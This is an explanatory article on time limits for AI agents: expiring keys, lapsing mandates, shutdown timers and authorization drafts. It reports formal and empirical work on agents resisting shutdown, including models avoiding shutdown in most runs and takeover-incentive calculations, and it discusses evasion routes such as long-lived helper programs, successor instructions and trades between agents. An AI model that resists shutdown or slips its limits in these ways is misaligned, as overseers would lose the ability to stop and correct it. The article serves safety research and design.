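# Time Limits on AI Agents: Lapsing Mandates, Expiring Memory and Renewed Human Approval

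## What time limits on AI agents are, and why they were proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal someone has given it. A time limit on an agent ends something it relies on after a set period. The program may stop running, a permission or password may expire, stored notes may be deleted, or the agent may have to wait for a person to approve its next action. Software companies have ordinary reasons for such limits, chiefly that people forget about programs they have started. A more theoretical reason comes from research on the risks of advanced AI. An agent with a distant goal may have an incentive to keep itself running and gather resources, and limiting its time looks like a way to weaken that incentive.

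Suppose an engineer asks an agent to watch a new software release for a week, reading the error logs every half hour, repairing small faults and reporting anything larger. Throughout the week, the program must keep running, or a scheduler must keep starting it. The agent must also keep its permission to change the code, a digital key that the code server accepts, and its notes. Without the notes, it will investigate a fault on Thursday that it already explained on Monday. The engineer will probably also want the agent to ask before taking a drastic step, such as withdrawing the release from customers.

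A limit can apply at each of these points. The program can stop after an hour, the permission can have an end date, the key can expire overnight, the notes can be deleted at the end of the week, and the withdrawal can wait for the engineer's approval. At least one product on sale already has such a limit. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deletes a session's repeating tasks seven days after they are created, so that a forgotten loop cannot run indefinitely.

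An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case the engineer's employer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, distinguishes the principal from the operator, who approves or interrupts on the principal's behalf, and from the people affected by the agent's actions (here, the customers), who may have authorised nothing. A mandate is a recorded permission to pursue a stated task within stated bounds, including an end date. A session is one continuous run of the agent with its working context, which is the text currently available to the underlying model. A mandate lapses when it reaches its end date without being renewed. Renewal, or re-authorization, is a fresh decision by the principal to let the mandate continue. Unlike revocation, which someone must carry out, a lapse ends the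 agent's permission even if everybody forgets about it.

Most of these limits sit outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tools and stores its access keys. Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, observes in the preprint *Artificial Id* that in common harnesses a schedule sets when a run starts, an objective sets the result to pursue, and separate rules determine when to retry or stop. An engineer can therefore shorten an agent's run without changing the model's goal.

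### The argument from instrumental convergence

The ordinary argument for time limits does not depend on what agents' goals are. Zhu and Cai point out that a scheduled agent that can repeatedly change live systems may encounter policies that have changed since it was set up, assumptions that have expired, or people nobody had considered. They want such agents to have explicit renewal conditions, along with revocation, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records.

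The theoretical case rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals, meaning goals pursued for their own sake, give an agent reason to seek the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In his account, goal-seeking systems would improve themselves, then clarify their goals into something like an economic utility function, and then protect that function from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. On this view, an agent with a harmless goal could still cause harm through the means it uses to pursue that goal.

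Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument for self-preservation into the form that most later writers use. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make that goal more likely to come about by acting later. It therefore has a reason now to still be around then, even if it places no value on its own survival. The strength of this reason depends on how far into the future the goal extends. If the release watcher aims only at a correct report on tonight's logs, it gains nothing by being in operation next month, but if it aims at the health of the software over ten years, it will have many later chances to help and so has more reason to stay in operation.

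A mathematical version came from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds consisting of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward attached to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 settles how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. An agent with γ = 0 attends only to the next state, while one with γ close to 1 gives the far future nearly the weight of the present. The power of a state s is then, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions R:

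POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best course of action from s, E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ nears 1. In the model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, plus more. For every reward function that makes the smaller region the better choice, a swap produces one that makes the larger region better, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger region as the smaller. Since the shutdown state offers only one option, Turner and colleagues conclude that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions.

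In worlds with the exact symmetry just described, the result holds for every γ above zero, so impatience alone does not remove the tendency. At γ = 0, neither region has an advantage if every state draws its reward from the same distribution. A longer horizon does increase the amount of reward worth giving up to avoid shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth ½ · 1/(1 − γ) on average, and a state that leaves the agent two places to settle is worth ½ + ⅔ · γ/(1 − γ). The difference is γ/(6(1 − γ)), which is about 0.17 at γ = 0.5, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. If avoiding shutdown means giving up one unit of reward, then on average it is worthwhile for the second and third of those agents but not for the first. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent with γ near 1 would also accumulate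 resources to the detriment of others.

### How far the argument reaches

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument slides between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he has other values.

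He also has a more technical objection to the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which an agent can wander forever but never leave. By the theorems' method of counting, most reward functions then favour entering it. If this works on real agents, the danger has an easy remedy. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being switched off, we learn little from counting states about how agents regard shutdown. He adds that although most swaps of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, the agent acts on the values it has, and training, which Turner and colleagues do not model, may make the swapped values very unlikely.

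Other philosophers take intermediate positions. Gallow, who tested the convergence thesis with decision theory, also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but as Thorstad reports him, disempowering people could close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption of discounted rewards, lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way, and still finds that power is a convergent goal. However, the options an agent might face cannot all be ranked by power, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It is more informative when absolute or near-absolute power is within the agent's reach, which is not the case for a release watcher. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the narrower step to resisting shutdown, finding that it needs strong further premises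 and that the empirical evidence does not yet make up for their absence.

These objections seem to count more against the leap to catastrophe than against the modest claim it starts from. Thorstad does not dispute that claim, which is that an agent with unfinished work and a way to extend its own access has some reason to extend it. How often that reason prevails over the agent's other aims is an empirical question, which the theorems do not answer. A principal can want time limits because of the modest claim, or simply because people forget things, but anyone who offers them as protection against an AI takeover has to defend the longer argument for catastrophe.

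### Operating span and planning horizon

Bostrom's derivation depends on an agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers results when choosing what to do now. The limits in the release example restrict the agent's operating span, or how long it can keep acting toward one aim before something outside it must let it continue.

How long an agent runs and how far ahead it plans can differ greatly. An agent with a one-hour limit may aim for a product to have as many users as possible a year from now. The limit doesn't change that aim, and the agent could spend the hour scheduling messages for later months, writing instructions for the next agent, or persuading an employee to take on the project. A help-desk agent may run continuously for a year and still plan only a few minutes ahead, if it considers only the current request when deciding what to do.

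A third quantity, the effective horizon, matters most to the people an agent affects. It is how far into the future the agent actually steers events, given its aims and the limits on it. The one-hour agent has an effective horizon of a year if its scheduled messages go out and have their intended effect. If it can leave nothing behind, its effective horizon shrinks to about an hour, whatever its aims.

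Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training in order to gain power later. It uses the term "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time that training directly pressures a model to care about, and asks whether models might develop goals that extend beyond it. One possibility it considers is that such goals arise without any plan to game the training. If that can happen, a designer cannot infer how far ahead a model plans from the length of its training tasks, just as they cannot infer it from the length of its run.

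Software agents also depend less on their own survival to achieve their goals. Bostrom notes that an agent that can copy itself need not care about any particular running instance, and that for such agents preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Stopping one run then does little to set back the agent's goal, provided that another run takes it up. A limit on how long an agent operates might therefore leave its convergent reason for self-preservation in place and only redirect it towards preserving a successor.

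The "time horizon" in reports of AI progress is a different quantity from these. Kwa and colleagues introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, and Zhu and Cai warn against reading it as how long an agent can safely be left alone. It still matters for operating spans, because if an agent can do a person's week of work in an hour, a one-hour limit allows it to do as much as a person could in a week, with the consequences that follow.

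A time limit can shorten an agent's operating span, its planning horizon or both. An expiring key directly shortens only the operating span. A shutdown timer is meant to shorten the planning horizon by making the agent indifferent to whatever happens after a fixed date.

### What persists

The question is harder to answer because an agent can continue in more than one way. Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds, which they insist are not interchangeable. Below is each kind as it applies to the release watcher, with the limit that would end it.

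| What persists | In the release example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction: the conversation over many turns | The engineer's instructions and the exchange since | A session reset, which starts the agent again without its working context |
| Task: work that can pause and resume | The half-hourly check | An end date on the schedule |
| Episodic memory: stored observations | The note on Monday's fault | Memory expiry |
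| Skill: procedures kept for reuse | A script the agent wrote to sort error messages | Deleting the script |
| Environment: changes in the world outside | The code the agent has altered | Someone undoing the change |
| Authority: credentials and permission to act | The key and the mandate | Expiry of the key, lapse of the mandate |

If the engineer resets the session on Wednesday, the conversation is gone, but the schedule starts the agent again half an hour later with its notes, its script and a working key, and it may well carry on as before. If the key expires instead, the agent can no longer change the code, but it keeps its notes and its task and resumes as soon as anyone issues a new key. Zhu and Cai regard durable permission as a different kind of risk from durable memory, and the example suggests why. An agent that has lost only its key can at worst misinform the engineer, while one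 that has lost only its notes can still alter the software, with no record of why it was asked to.

A small simulation by Shkolnikov is an extreme example of behaviour outlasting the controllers that produce it. Simple controllers, too small to reason, took turns steering one simulated body, each for a limited lifetime that drained twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of one still alive took over the same body, with its position and momentum unchanged. No controller lasted, and none received a reward for finding food, but in one test world the share of time spent near food rose from 0.034 to between 0.684 and 0.856. This happened through selection, without planning, so it is weak evidence about agents built on language models. It does show that a system can keep a lasting tendency even when its parts are short-lived, as long as something carries over.

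There is little evidence about how real agents perform over long periods. Zhu and Cai find the evidence much stronger for completing bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months. The environment row of the table is the hardest for any time limit to affect, because it holds what the agent has already done. If the release watcher altered the payment code on Tuesday and every limit in the example took effect on Wednesday, customers would still be paying through the altered code on Thursday.

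## How a fixed end date changes what an agent has reason to do

An agent with nothing to gain after Friday has little reason to keep running on Saturday. This is the formal argument for time limits, and it holds when the end date is part of the agent's own objective, meaning whatever its choices serve to increase. Most of the limits on the release watcher, such as an expiring key, shorten the time it can operate without changing its objective.

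### The value of continuing

Take an agent that earns a reward r in every period in which it runs, and suppose that after each period it has a chance p of continuing to the next. It earns r for certain in the first period, r with probability p in the second, r with probability p² in the third, and so on. Its expected total is

r + pr + p²r + … = r/(1 − p)

If an agent earns reward r at each step and continues to the next step with probability p, its expected total reward is 2r at p = 0.5, 10r at p = 0.9 and 100r at p = 0.99. The agent would lose this amount if someone switched it off now, so its incentive to stay on rises steeply as continuation becomes more certain.

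The chance p has the same effect on this sum as the discount rate γ in Turner and colleagues' model. With a constant reward r, the discounted sum, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the return, is r/(1 − γ). An agent that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of stopping after every period therefore values its future exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 that is sure to run forever. If an agent both discounts and might stop, the two factors multiply and the total becomes r/(1 − γp).

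The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot change p. The discount rate γ is part of the agent's objective, while p is a fact about the world, such as the chance that a machine keeps working or that a principal renews a mandate. If the agent can change p, a low p gives it a reason to raise p, whereas a low γ gives it less reason to fix anything.

A fixed end date also differs from discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes problems that last a fixed number of steps from those that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that a fixed end keeps the total reward finite without a discount rate, and that leaving the rate out avoids a systematic bias toward early rewards. The difference matters when later rewards are very large. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half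 a percent of its full value, so a reward two hundred times the usual size still outweighs one available now. If the objective ends at step ten, a reward at step fifty counts for nothing, however large it is. Arguments about power-seeking often rely on a small chance of an enormous future reward, and a fixed end excludes rewards after that date from the total, whereas discounting only shrinks them.

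### When resisting shutdown pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how patient an agent must be before it gains by fighting its overseers. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work.) In his model, the agent earns r at each step, and its overseers shut it down with probability q at each step, so q is 1 − p in the notation above. The agent can instead seize control. The attempt always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown forever, but it costs the agent a one-off amount K and the reward for that step. The two courses are worth:

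Staying under control: r/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Seizing control now: −K + γr/(1 − γ)

If seizing control costs nothing beyond the lost step, the two are equal at the discount rate

γ* = (1 − √q)/(1 − q)

which simplifies to 1/(1 + √q). With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, γ* is about 0.91, and any more patient agent gains by taking over. A higher cost pushes the threshold closer to 1.

Saklakov also calculates the largest penalty an agent could take for a takeover and still gain from it. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, the limit is 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it falls to 3.74 steps. An agent with γ = 0.5 loses by taking over even with no penalty and a 50% risk, because it gives up the present step's reward and discounts the later gains too heavily for them to make up the loss.

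The model is deliberately simple, and some of its assumptions favour conflict, such as that takeover never fails. If a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, the patient agent facing a 1% risk would need slightly better than even odds of success for a costless attempt to be worthwhile. Saklakov also concludes that a capable, patient agent will turn to confrontation by default unless its designers align it strongly or institutions constrain it. His aligned agent stays peaceful because he gives it an extremely large K, so the model assumes the difference between safe and unsafe agents and doesn't explain it. The model is more useful for showing how the incentive for confrontation changes with patience, risk and cost.

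Saklakov's agent has no end date, but one is easy to add. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, and earns nothing after step ten whether or not it has seized control. Staying under control is worth 9.56 steps of reward on average. Seizing control uses one step and secures the other nine, so it's worth only 9, even if the takeover loses the agent nothing more (K = 0). With K at zero, seizing control becomes the better choice at fifteen steps. With a hundred steps left, the agent would gain from a takeover even if K were as high as about 35 steps of reward. A deadline therefore removes the motive in this model only if it comes soon enough that the risk of shutdown before it stays small. Whether the period is an hour or a week matters less than how much the agent can earn in it.

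### The shutdown timer

So far the agent merely earns nothing after the deadline, which gives it no reason to go on and no reason to stop either. The shutdown timer, a construction from 2022, adds a reason to stop. For the first T steps the agent earns its ordinary task reward, which must lie between a lowest value L and a highest value U at every step. One further step then serves as a check. If the agent has shut down, it receives zero, and if it is still running, it receives a penalty of

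C · T · (U − L)

The product T(U − L) is the largest difference the agent's choices could make to its total task reward. The designer picks C, a number greater than 1. For a ten-step task with rewards from 0 to 1 and C = 100, the penalty is 1,000.

An agent that maximises expected reward will then have shut down by the deadline with probability at least 1 − 1/C, which here is 99%. This assumes that the agent has some plan that is certain to shut it down in time. If a plan left more than a 1% chance of the agent still running at the check, the expected penalty would be more than 10 points. The task can earn the agent at most 10 points, so the plan's expected reward would be below zero. A plan that is certain to shut the agent down has an expected reward of at least zero, because no step of the task has a negative reward, so the agent would choose that plan instead.

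The general proof has the same shape. If a plan shuts the agent down in time with a probability s below 1 − 1/C, its value is at most

T·U − (1 − s) · C · T(U − L) < T·U − T(U − L) = T·L

and a plan that shuts down for certain is worth at least T·L. The 99% is a floor, and an optimal agent would usually do better. It would accept even a 0.5% risk of running over only in return for five extra points. Raising C to 10,000 lifts the floor to 99.99% and the penalty to 100,000.

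The rewards in this scheme depend on the time, so the agent needs the current step as an input. A designer can calculate the best action at each step by working backwards from the check, after which the agent has nothing left to earn. Because every reward is tied to a particular step, the plan that is best at step one remains best at step six, and the agent has no reason to rewrite its objective halfway through. It also has no reason to corrupt its clock, because a wrong clock would lead it past the deadline, which its present objective counts as a loss of 1,000 points.

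Much of the earlier work on shutdown concerned a button that a person could press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave such a button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers the reverse. A designer who wants the agent to leave the button alone has to make it exactly indifferent between the two. The timer avoids this difficulty because step ten arrives whatever the agent does, so there is no press for the agent to prevent or bring about.

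For the same reason, the timer does not make an agent obedient. One of Thornley's requirements is that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, and the timer gives it no reason to do that. Suppose the engineer discovers at step three that the agent is repairing the wrong release and tells it to stop. The agent could lose seven points by stopping and would lose none by ignoring her, as long as it has shut down by the check. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something foul but drops it when its owner asks, because its preferences also depend on the request. The timer contains no term for requests.

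### Objections to the timer

An agent with a deadline still has reason to gain any power that is useful before the deadline. Suppose it can earn up to one point in each of ten steps. If it spends two steps securing itself against interruption, it gives up at most two points, which is worthwhile if it sees a better than one in five chance of losing all ten to an early shutdown. Supporters of time-bounded objectives can answer that a deadline limits how much reward a shutdown can take away. If the stream of reward is unlimited, even a tiny chance of shutdown can justify diverting a great deal of effort from the task. An agent whose task ends in ten minutes also gains nothing from a takeover that needs a day. This is a good answer for slow or weak agents, but a very capable agent may be able to do serious damage in a few hours. A deadline that allows time for the most ambitious projects also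 allows time for the harm that people fear.

Other agents may also have longer horizons. Suppose one of them offers the release watcher extra computing power tonight in exchange for lasting access to the customer database. The watcher has no use for the database after its deadline, so it gives up nothing it values. Several agents with short but overlapping lifetimes might even sustain a long-term arrangement through such trades, although none of them looks far ahead. A time limit also offers no protection if the task rewards imitating people, since people plan for the long term. Supporters of time limits claim only that a limit adds no motive for long-term power to a task that didn't already reward it. That is true, but the designer still has to check whether the task itself rewards long-term power.

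The penalty depends only on whether the agent itself has shut down, not on whether its successors have. A helper program that the agent starts at step four can still be running at step four hundred without the agent being penalized. The agent gains nothing from a long-lived helper, but it can create one with no extra effort by leaving out an end date, because ordinary software runs until someone or something stops it. The designer could count the agent as shut down only when everything it has started has also stopped. The 99% guarantee would then depend on a definition that covers every kind of helper, including a person whom the agent has persuaded to carry on its work.

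Doubts about the clock are easier to handle. An agent that merely earns nothing after the deadline might keep running in case its clock is fast. The 1,000-point penalty for running late gives it a reason to stop instead. Since it can gain at most ten points by continuing, it does better to stop as soon as it sees a more than 1% chance that the check will catch it running.

An agent's doubt about whether it has really shut down is a harder problem. Suppose the off-switch fails once in a thousand times. The guarantee weakens only from 99% to 98.9%, but even an agent that does everything right faces an expected penalty of one point. It has reason to give up as much as a point to reduce that risk, perhaps by setting up a second program that will switch it off if the first attempt fails. Raising C to 10,000 increases the expected penalty to a hundred points, ten times what the whole task can earn,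 and the agent would do almost anything to make its own shutdown more certain. The designer should therefore keep C well below one divided by the failure rate, here 1,000, and accept a weaker guarantee. That may still not be enough for an agent that finishes early, since it loses nothing by using all its spare steps on precautions. Adding a small preference for using little energy once the task is complete might help, though that change has no proof of its own.

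The most serious objection is that training may not produce the agent the proof describes, which maximises the specified reward exactly. A computer can calculate that agent's behaviour for small problems, but the calculation is infeasible for systems like modern AI, so developers train a neural network by rewarding it over many attempts. The network may learn a goal that earns the same reward in training but differs from the specified reward elsewhere, including in how far into the future it extends. I know of no answer to this objection within the construction itself, and its supporters accept that the result depends on how well the training works.

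### Limits imposed from outside

Even a perfect proof about the timer would not directly apply to an expiring key or a lapsed mandate. In the models above, the timer changes the agent's reward, while outside limits such as these change only what happens after the agent acts. To the agent, they are further obstacles or circumstances to plan around.

Saklakov's model shows how large the difference can be between an outside deadline and one inside the agent's objective. His agent with γ = 0.99 would sacrifice up to 48.75 steps of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown. If that risk is replaced with a certain shutdown after step ten, which the agent could cancel by seizing control, staying under control is worth 9.56 steps of reward and seizing control is still worth 99, so the agent would sacrifice up to about 89. The outside deadline nearly doubles its incentive to resist, while the same deadline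 inside its objective removes the incentive. Real agents usually can't cancel a deadline, let alone for a known amount of reward, and an outside limit they can't escape works whatever their goals are. But the calculation shows that an outside limit works because it is hard to escape, not because the agent loses interest in continuing.

Most language models that run as agents weren't trained on a reward that ends when their mandate does. When the release watcher's mandate lapses, the server simply stops accepting its key. While it works, the model acts on the tendencies its training left and the instructions in its context, and isn't maximising any reward. *ShutdownMod* (2026) gives some evidence of how these tendencies affect a model's response to an order to stop. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded runs of agents at work and tested how seven recent models responded. When agents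 didn't comply, the reasons they stated included putting the task first and doubting the authority of the request. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a model's behaviour, but an agent that puts its task first has kept its aim when someone asks it to stop.

An instruction can partly substitute for a time-bounded objective, because a model that follows instructions takes its aims partly from them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a list of maths problems learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable of the thirteen models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to the prompt to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. By analogy, telling the release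 watcher that its job ends on Friday might shorten how far ahead it plans as well as how long it runs. How reliably this works would vary between models, and no theorem covers it.

### Whether current training produces long planning horizons

A time limit imposed from outside leaves a model's objectives unchanged, but this matters little if today's models plan only a short way ahead. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, defended a view of this kind in a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for the company. He was discussing the worry that developers will accidentally train models to deceive them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, runs over attempts lasting "a week or a month at most", he said. The natural prediction is that a model will learn to get a high score by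 the end of that period, by cheating if necessary, whereas taking over the world serves only much longer-term goals. Shah finds it plausible that deception learned on short tasks would generalise to long ones, and he knew of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't expect it.

Robert Wiblin, the episode's host, puts the limit at a week in his summary and states it as current practice, which is firmer than what Shah said. The difference matters because one reply to Shah depends on a single phrase in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". If OpenAI also trains on attempts that long, models may already be learning to seek a high score at the end of periods longer than a week, and Shah's prediction would be less reassuring.

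The evidence for this reply is thin. The OpenAI post describes how long models act in use and doesn't give the length of any training attempt. Developers can train a model on tasks lasting hours and then leave it running for days. The post reports that OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions better over long runs, so some of the training was aimed at long runs, whatever their length. Even attempts lasting several weeks would fit within Shah's outer figure of a month. The reply therefore weakens the claim in the episode summary more than it weakens Shah's own, but it suggests that the premise may not hold for long.

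*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, gives some support to Shah's picture from a more worried starting point. It speculates that current models try to appear to have done a task well, sometimes at the expense of other aims, and attributes this mostly to a jumble of motivations that worked in training rather than to coherent misaligned goals. A motive to look successful at the end of a task is close to what Shah predicts, and it extends only to the moment when someone judges the work.

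Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that a time limit in training gives a model goals with the same limit. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes could learn that goal, or it could learn to collect as many as possible over all time. Both goals may get the same reward, and training might favor the second if it is simpler for the model to represent. Human evolution may be a precedent. It has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for results a trillion years away, yet some people care about the very distant future.

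A developer can also misjudge the length of what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the period that training pressures a model to care about. It may be longer than the unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. He reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which, each day, an agent could take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. Under a common training method, simple agents learned to take the point, as one would expect if each day were a separate episode. Under Q-learning, some agents gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method ignored rewards on later days. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. Agents that had often given points away often received points from the day before, and when they gave again, the method credited those points to giving.

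Developers may also lengthen an agent's horizon on purpose. A company that wants an agent to build up its profits over years can't wait years to give each reward, so it may reward actions that its staff judge likely to pay off eventually. The model might learn to please the staff, but Carlsmith points out that if their judgment is good enough, the model that scores best could be one that really aims at long-term profit. Shah's figures for the length of training attempts don't rule this out, because a model can earn a reward within days by pursuing a goal that is years away.

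Adding a shutdown timer to training wouldn't rule out long-term goals. A model that aimed to collect gold coins over all time could leave instructions for another program to continue collecting, then shut down at the deadline. It would meet the shutdown requirement and receive its full reward, because training doesn't score what happens afterwards.

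## Mandates and scheduled tasks that lapse

A model with long-term goals can still work under a mandate that ends on Friday, because the end date is stored in a record outside the model, where other software can check it. Many agents have no such record. They hold an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. A token may last only fifteen minutes, but the agent's software refreshes it, so access doesn't end with the task. *From Passports to Power of Attorney* describes this gap.

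Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, distinguishes an authorised agent from an authorised action. A person approves a task, and the agent acts on it later, when the person is absent. A valid token shows that someone gave this agent authority at some point, but not that this payment, to this supplier, for this amount, falls within what the person agreed to. Asking the person again before each of a thousand actions would defeat the purpose of delegating. Yossif therefore wants the person's original constraints in a signed form that any service can check without consulting the agent.

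Yossif sets out requirements but no mechanism. Two other proposals from 2026, by McGuinness and Kroehl, supply mechanisms. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. None is a standard, and Yossif notes that no IETF working group has adopted the problem statement. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author posts a new version.

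### What a mandate records

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, builds on OAuth, the protocol behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. McGuinness calls the mandate a Mission. The draft's main example is an agent that reconciles a company's invoices:

| Part of the mandate | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Task | Reconcile the third-quarter invoices |
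| Allowed actions | Read invoices issued from July to September, and write journal entries |
| Spending cap | $500 for each journal entry |
| Start | 15 October 2026 |
| End | 31 December 2026 |
| Approver | The user on whose behalf the agent works |
| State | Active |

The agent first submits a description of the task. The authorization server, the program that issues tokens, works out what permissions the task needs and shows them to the approver. An approver who saw only the goal, such as "reconcile the invoices", wouldn't know whether the agent could also delete them. Once the approver consents, the server stores the record with separate digital fingerprints of the task and the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later tampering. After that, only the record's state can change.

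The spending cap applies to each entry, and none of the five constraints that McGuinness defines limits the total, so a hundred entries could move $50,000.

### How a service checks an action

When the agent tries to post an entry, the accounting system checks the permissions in the agent's token. It refuses an entry for $600 or a request to read an October invoice. It must also refuse if the permission carries a constraint it can't interpret or enforce, since ignoring the constraint would widen the mandate. The system doesn't check whether an entry serves the task, so forty wrong entries of $400 each would pass. McGuinness leaves evaluating individual actions to a separate layer of software.

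*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) puts the mandate into a signed document that the agent presents to each service. Its three blocks list the permitted actions, the limits on them, and the start and end times. In Kroehl's examples, a travel agent may read, book and pay at two named websites, for up to $500 per transaction, between 10:00 and 18:00 on a single day. The service checks the signature and the signer's right to issue the envelope, then that all the required parts are present, then that the current time is within the limits. Finally, it sends the agent a fresh random value to sign, so that a thief who has only copied the envelope can't use it.

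An issuer can add finer rules for particular kinds of action, each marked allow, hold or forbid. The service refuses any action that no rule covers, and a forbid rule overrides an allow rule. A hold rule produces the answer "pending" instead of yes or no. This resembles what Yossif calls an escalating constraint, which returns the decision to the person when the agent reaches it, whereas a hard constraint blocks the action. An end date can work either way, ending the agent's permission for good or stopping the agent and sending the principal a request to renew.

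Kroehl quotes a May 2026 framework for agentic AI from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, which recommends that an agent's permissions be tied to a time or a session and that the agent be unable to transfer them.

### What happens at the end date

In the invoice example, the mandate expires at the end of 31 December and can't become active again. The authorization server then refuses every request for a new token, including refreshes. No token may expire later than the mandate, so the agent's access ends at the same time.

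Revocation is slower because tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire, which takes up to five minutes in McGuinness's example. A service can avoid this delay by checking the mandate with the authorization server at every request, but each check requires an extra exchange.

Expiry also works without a connection, because a service needs only a correct clock to detect it. To learn of a revocation, the service has to contact another system. If an envelope names an address for checking revocation, Kroehl requires the service to query it and to refuse the action when no usable answer arrives. A service may make exceptions only under a policy set in advance, and only for envelopes whose risk rating permits them. Unless an exception applies, a missing answer stops the action just as a revocation would, so an agent gains nothing by blocking the check. However, one broken server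 can halt every agent that depends on it.

Expiry also stops useful work if nobody remembers to renew the mandate. This matters little for the invoice agent, which can stand idle for a few days, but much more for an agent that watches for fraud, unless someone else takes over when it stops.

Neither expiry nor revocation reverses what an agent has already done. If the invoice agent has posted forty of a hundred related entries when its mandate expires, the forty remain and the other sixty are never posted, which may leave the accounts in a worse state than if it had never started. McGuinness's core draft has no paused state from which the agent could later resume with permission. A companion draft adds one, but a state for waiting on a person's approval remains future work. In the meantime, a principal could withdraw permission to start new batches a day before withdrawing permission to finish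 those already under way.

An end date can also come too late. If the agent finishes on 22 October, it keeps its permission to write journal entries for another ten weeks, because the core draft has no state for a completed task. Someone must remember to revoke the mandate, which the end date was supposed to make unnecessary. Kroehl adds that dates limit how long a mandate lasts but don't show that the conditions behind it still hold.

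### Counting runs, money and finished tasks

A time limit is the easiest kind for an outside party to check, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent does. Kroehl's example limits include ten actions per hour, which allows about eighty actions over the eight-hour envelope, or roughly $40,000 at $500 each. But the hourly limit is marked as optional, so a service that doesn't recognise it may ignore it, leaving no cap on the total.

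Limits on an agent's uses or spending are hard to enforce because someone has to keep count, and each service sees only its own share of the agent's actions. Kroehl designs the finer rules so that two independent checkers, given the same mandate and transaction, always reach the same result, so these rules cannot depend on stored counters or on how much of a budget the agent has already spent. An envelope can be valid for a single use, but then all the servers that might accept it must share a list of the envelopes they have already accepted.

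McGuinness has the authorization server do the counting, and the server can cap how many times it issues tokens under one mandate. With a cap of a hundred and tokens that last five minutes, the invoice agent would have at most eight hours and twenty minutes of access, spread in any way over the eleven weeks. Such a cap measures the agent's working time better than the calendar does, but it is still a poor measure of how much work the agent does, since a fast agent can do a great deal in five minutes.

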